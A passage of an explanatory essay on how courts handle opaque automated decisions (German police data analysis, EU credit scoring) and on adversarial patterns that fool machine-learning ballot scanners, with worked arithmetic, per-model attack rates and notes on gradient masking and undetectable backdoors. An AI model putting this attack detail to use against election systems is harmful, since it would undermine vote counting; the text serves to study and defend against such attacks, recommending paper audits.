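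When a passenger first complains, the authorities must explain how the criteria and the programs work in enough detail for the passenger to decide whether to sue, though they do not necessarily have to reveal the criteria themselves. If the passenger sues, the court must be able to examine the criteria and how the programs applied them. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless this would threaten state security.

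### Police data analysis: published rules and independent officials

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a data analysis platform from the American company Palantir, and named its version hessenDATA. It connects police records that officers previously had to search separately, including case files, phone connection data and data extracted from seized phones. Hesse had given 2,099 people access by the end of 2022, and police used it in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, they were trying to prevent crimes and did not need to show a specific danger. Eleven people challenged the laws that allowed such analysis in Hesse and Hamburg, although Hamburg had never used its law.

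The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) held that the Hesse and Hamburg laws violated people's right to control their personal data, to the extent that they allowed precautionary analysis. Neither law limited the data or the methods enough. Case files contain the names of victims and witnesses, so the software could direct suspicion at people who had done nothing to attract it. The judges declared Hamburg's provision void and let Hesse's stay in force under strict conditions until the end of September 2023 at the latest.

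Hesse used an ordinary algorithm, but bidt's *artificial intelligence in court* points out that its law was broad enough to permit AI. The Court therefore set standards for AI as well. Citing the EU ruling on passenger data, it warned that the results of machine learning can become harder and harder for people to scrutinise, until the state can no longer control the technology. It added that outsiders might manipulate software from a private company or another country without being noticed. This concern is close to the worry about secret loyalties.

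Police may use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards. If lawmakers want to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger to particularly important interests, such as people's lives, the law must limit the data and methods and expressly exclude self-learning systems. The Court did not say which safeguards would be enough in other cases, because the complainants had not properly raised that point.

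People usually don't learn that the police have analysed their data, so they can't challenge it in court. To make up for this, the authorities must publish general rules on which data and methods they use and document how they apply them. Officers must also give written reasons in each case. Data protection officials can then check whether the police followed the rules, and may do so by random sampling. The judgment does not entitle citizens to Palantir's source code.

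The judges did not list permitted methods, because the limits depend on how much data the police use and how strong their grounds are. Brodowski (2024), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's 2023 Judgment on Automated Data Analysis*, finds this balancing test complex and ambiguous. More rulings may clarify it. GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the case, reports two further complaints against rules in Bavaria and Hesse, both pending when it wrote.

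### Credit scores: an explanation instead of a formula

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract for 10 euros a month because an automated credit check had rated her as unable to pay. She asked the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, how it had reached this result. The agency withheld details, claiming they were trade secrets, and the little it told her suggested that her credit was good. The EU Court of Justice decided her case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

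EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The judges held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually used, in a form that she can understand. It might be enough to explain how different data about her would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell her that she would have passed the check if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. A complex formula or a detailed description of every calculation would not be enough.

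This fits the 2009 view that publishing source code does little for ordinary citizens. But the credit ruling requires only an explanation, and the woman who was refused could not tell from that alone whether it was true. In her case, what the agency told her contradicted the refusal.

If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access when trade secrets are involved. A claim of secrecy like the one that kept the Nedap test reports from the public would therefore not be enough on its own to deny access.

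| Ruling | Who gains access | To what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed cameras (2020) | The accused driver, who can involve an expert | Existing data relevant to the defence | After use |
| Passenger screening (2022) | The passenger and the court | An explanation of the criteria and programs, and in court normally the criteria themselves | After use |
| Police data analysis (2023) | The public | General rules on data and methods | In principle before use |
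| Police data analysis (2023) | Data protection officials | Records and reasons for individual searches | Mostly after use |
| Credit scores (2025) | The person scored | An explanation of the result | After use |
| Credit scores (2025) | An authority or court | Information the company claims is secret | After use |

None of these rulings entitles the public to examine the software before anyone uses it. Most of the rights also depend on a decision or an accusation, such as a fine, a police search or a refused contract. Someone who only suspects that a chatbot gives everyone slanted advice has no such decision or accusation to challenge.

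### When a model reads the ballots

If a German authority used machine learning to read or count ballots, the 2009 requirement would apply directly. The model would carry out an essential step of the election, so expert approval could not replace a check by citizens.

Ballot scanners are an obvious use for such a model. In the United States, voters usually fill in a small oval, or "bubble", beside a candidate's name. The scanner takes an image of each bubble and classifies it as marked or unmarked. A conventional program might count a bubble as marked if at least 30 percent of it is dark, so anyone who knows the rule can tell that a thin tick covering 10 percent will not count. Machine learning can be more accurate, and earlier researchers reported up to 99.9 percent accuracy with neural networks.

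Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, tested how easily someone could deceive such models. They imagined an attacker who gains control of the company that prints the ballots and adds a faint pattern to the bubble beside one candidate. Voters see an empty bubble, but the scanner reads it as filled in.

The simplest of their models shows how this can work. It turns each picture into 2,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the bubble counts as marked. Suppose an empty bubble scores −1 and the average weight, ignoring plus and minus signs, is 0.01. The attacker makes every pixel lighter or darker, depending on its weight, by 16 of 255 shades of grey, or about 0.063. These small changes all push the score up, by a total of 2,000 × 0.063 × 0.01, or about 1.25. The score is now 0.25,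 so the bubble counts as marked.

Printing and scanning blur such patterns. Mahmood and colleagues therefore printed 500 altered bubbles for each of six models on an ordinary office printer, scanned them and ran the models on the scans. The team judged changes of up to 16 shades to be invisible to voters.

| Model | Number of weights | Untouched empty bubbles read as marked | Altered empty bubbles read as marked |
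|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 2,001 | 15.2% | 100% |
| CaiT | About 57 million | 0% | 86.4% |
| Twins | About 56 million | 0% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-20 | About 570,000 | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| SimpleCNN | About 29,000 | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | About 15 million | 0% | 0% |

No official would buy the SVM, which misread many bubbles even when they were untouched. The larger models are more worrying, because CaiT and Twins made no mistakes on untouched bubbles but still misread bubbles with the pattern. The number of weights did not predict which models the pattern would affect.

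A low success rate can be enough to change the result of a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote, 45,000 for A and 43,000 for B, while 12,000 leave the race blank. The pattern is in B's bubble on every ballot and makes the scanner count the bubble as filled one time in ten. B gains 1,200 votes from the blank ballots. On 4,500 of A's ballots, the scanner detects two marks and returns the ballot to the voter. If 30 percent of these voters submit it anyway, A loses 1,350 votes, and B wins 44,200 to 43,650. The rates come from an example by Mahmood and colleagues, who reach the same conclusion, although their vote shares add up to only 93 percent of the ballots.

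With these figures, the pattern would have to work about 8 percent of the time to change the winner, so the attack would succeed against Twins but not against ResNet-20. Scanners would also show thousands of voters a message that they had marked two candidates, which could arouse suspicion. The attack is less useful in a presidential race, where few people leave the ballot blank. But 21 of 776 state legislative races in five closely contested states had margins below 2 percent in 2020.

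Mahmood and colleagues deliberately used common research models rather than any scanner manufacturer's models. Their results show a risk and do not mean that anyone has attacked an election this way.

### What reviewers of a ballot-reading model can miss

Code review has the same limits for a ballot-reading model as for a language model. *Decentralized Verifiable Mail-in Ballot Counting for Postal Voting* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) points out that reviewers can see the model's structure and weights, but not how it learned them or whether somebody planted a backdoor. The SVM has only 2,001 weights, but a reader still could not tell from them at a glance how it treats a faint cross or a smudge.

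The training pictures also matter, because someone has to decide which of them show a mark. In the ballot study, an older optical scanner labeled them. Models trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles got less than 80 percent right on a collection with many borderline marks. Training on borderline marks raised this to more than 90 percent for five of the six models, but it also made most of them easier to attack. The printed attacks did not work against models trained only on clear marks. An election office would therefore have to choose between a model that reads unclear marks better and one that is harder to attack, and reading the code would not reveal this trade-off.

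Tests can also make a model look much safer than it is. To find a pattern, an attacker normally calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. Some of the models produced probabilities so close to 1 and 0 that the computer rounded them to exactly those values. The calculated effect of every change was then zero, which stalled the standard attack. One version of ResNet-20 still classified 64.7 percent of the pictures correctly under this attack when every pixel could change by up to 16 shades. When Mahmood and colleagues based the attack on the model's scores before rounding, the model classified none of the pictures correctly.

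An attacker can use a published model's weights to calculate the pattern. American voting guidelines ask manufacturers to disclose how their scanners classify marks, and Mahmood and colleagues recommend such openness despite the risk.

Xie and colleagues propose a different safeguard, in which observers from rival parties would each run the model on the scanned ballots and a public blockchain would settle any disagreement. One honest observer would be enough to expose a false calculation. The observers could also repeat the training to confirm that the weights came from the agreed data. These checks would prove that the computers ran the agreed model correctly, but the model could still misread an altered bubble, and every honest observer would then get the same wrong answer.

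### What the paper still provides

People who recount the paper by hand would not make this mistake, even if they knew nothing about the model. The attacker made the pattern too faint for voters to notice, so the people counting would also see an empty bubble.

In the example, the scanners recorded 2,550 of the 100,000 ballots wrongly. If officials compared 100 randomly chosen ballots with the scanners' records, they would have about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one of these errors. They could then continue as in a risk-limiting audit, up to a full hand count if necessary. This would correct the result even if nobody found out how the attacker had deceived the model.

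Officials must do this even when the result does not look close. Many places recount by hand only if the margin is below about 0.5 percent, so an attacker would aim for a slightly larger one. Officials must also look at the paper ballots, not stored scans, because *UnclearBallot* (2019) showed that software can automatically move voters' marks in scanned ballots.

The 2009 judgment accepted ballot scanners and did not exclude any kind of software. A scanner that uses a learned model could therefore meet the requirement if voters mark the paper ballots themselves and people can recount them. Publishing the model's weights could not replace the paper ballots.

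A recount does not help people whose ballots never reach the scanner. Some American election offices also use computer vision to compare the signature on a postal voting envelope with the one on file. If the software wrongly rejects a signature, the ballot stays in its envelope and nobody counts or recounts it. A person can still compare the signatures, but officials must arrange this and tell the voter about the problem before the result becomes final.
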